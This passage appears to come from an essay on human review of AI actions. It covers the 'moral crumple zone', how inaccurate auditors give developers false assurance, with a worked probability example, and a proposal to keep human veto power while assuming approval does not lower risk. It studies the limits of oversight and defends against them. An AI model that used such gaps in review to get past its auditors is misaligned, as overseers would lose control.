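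Others worry that a human decision gives false assurance. The European Union paper warns that adding a person does not by itself improve outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability. It cites Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which a human operator with little real control can end up taking the blame for a technology's failures, protecting the technology as a car's crumple zone protects the driver. An auditor who had ten minutes to review the pipeline change and approved it could easily be in that position.

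False assurance can also make a developer less safe than it would be with no reviewer at all. Suppose the developer believes its auditors are good judges, but they actually reject 10% of bad actions and 10% of acceptable ones. The developer thinks an approved action has a 0.11% chance of being bad, when the true figure is 1%, about nine times higher. The auditors haven't made any action more dangerous, but the developer might act on its mistaken belief, for example by giving the audited model wider permissions or cancelling another safeguard. Cancelling an automatic check that still works when nobody understands the action would be especially harmful.

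Much of this disagreement goes away if a person keeps the power to block an action, and the responsibility for letting it go ahead, while the developer's risk estimate assumes that approval does not change the risk until tests show otherwise. Those tests would have to cover the kind of work in question and the current audited model, because ratings from oversight games cannot yet predict how large a capability gap an auditor can handle. For the pipeline change, the auditor would still have to sign, but the developer would decide whether to pay for a trial run or a specialist as though nobody had signed.
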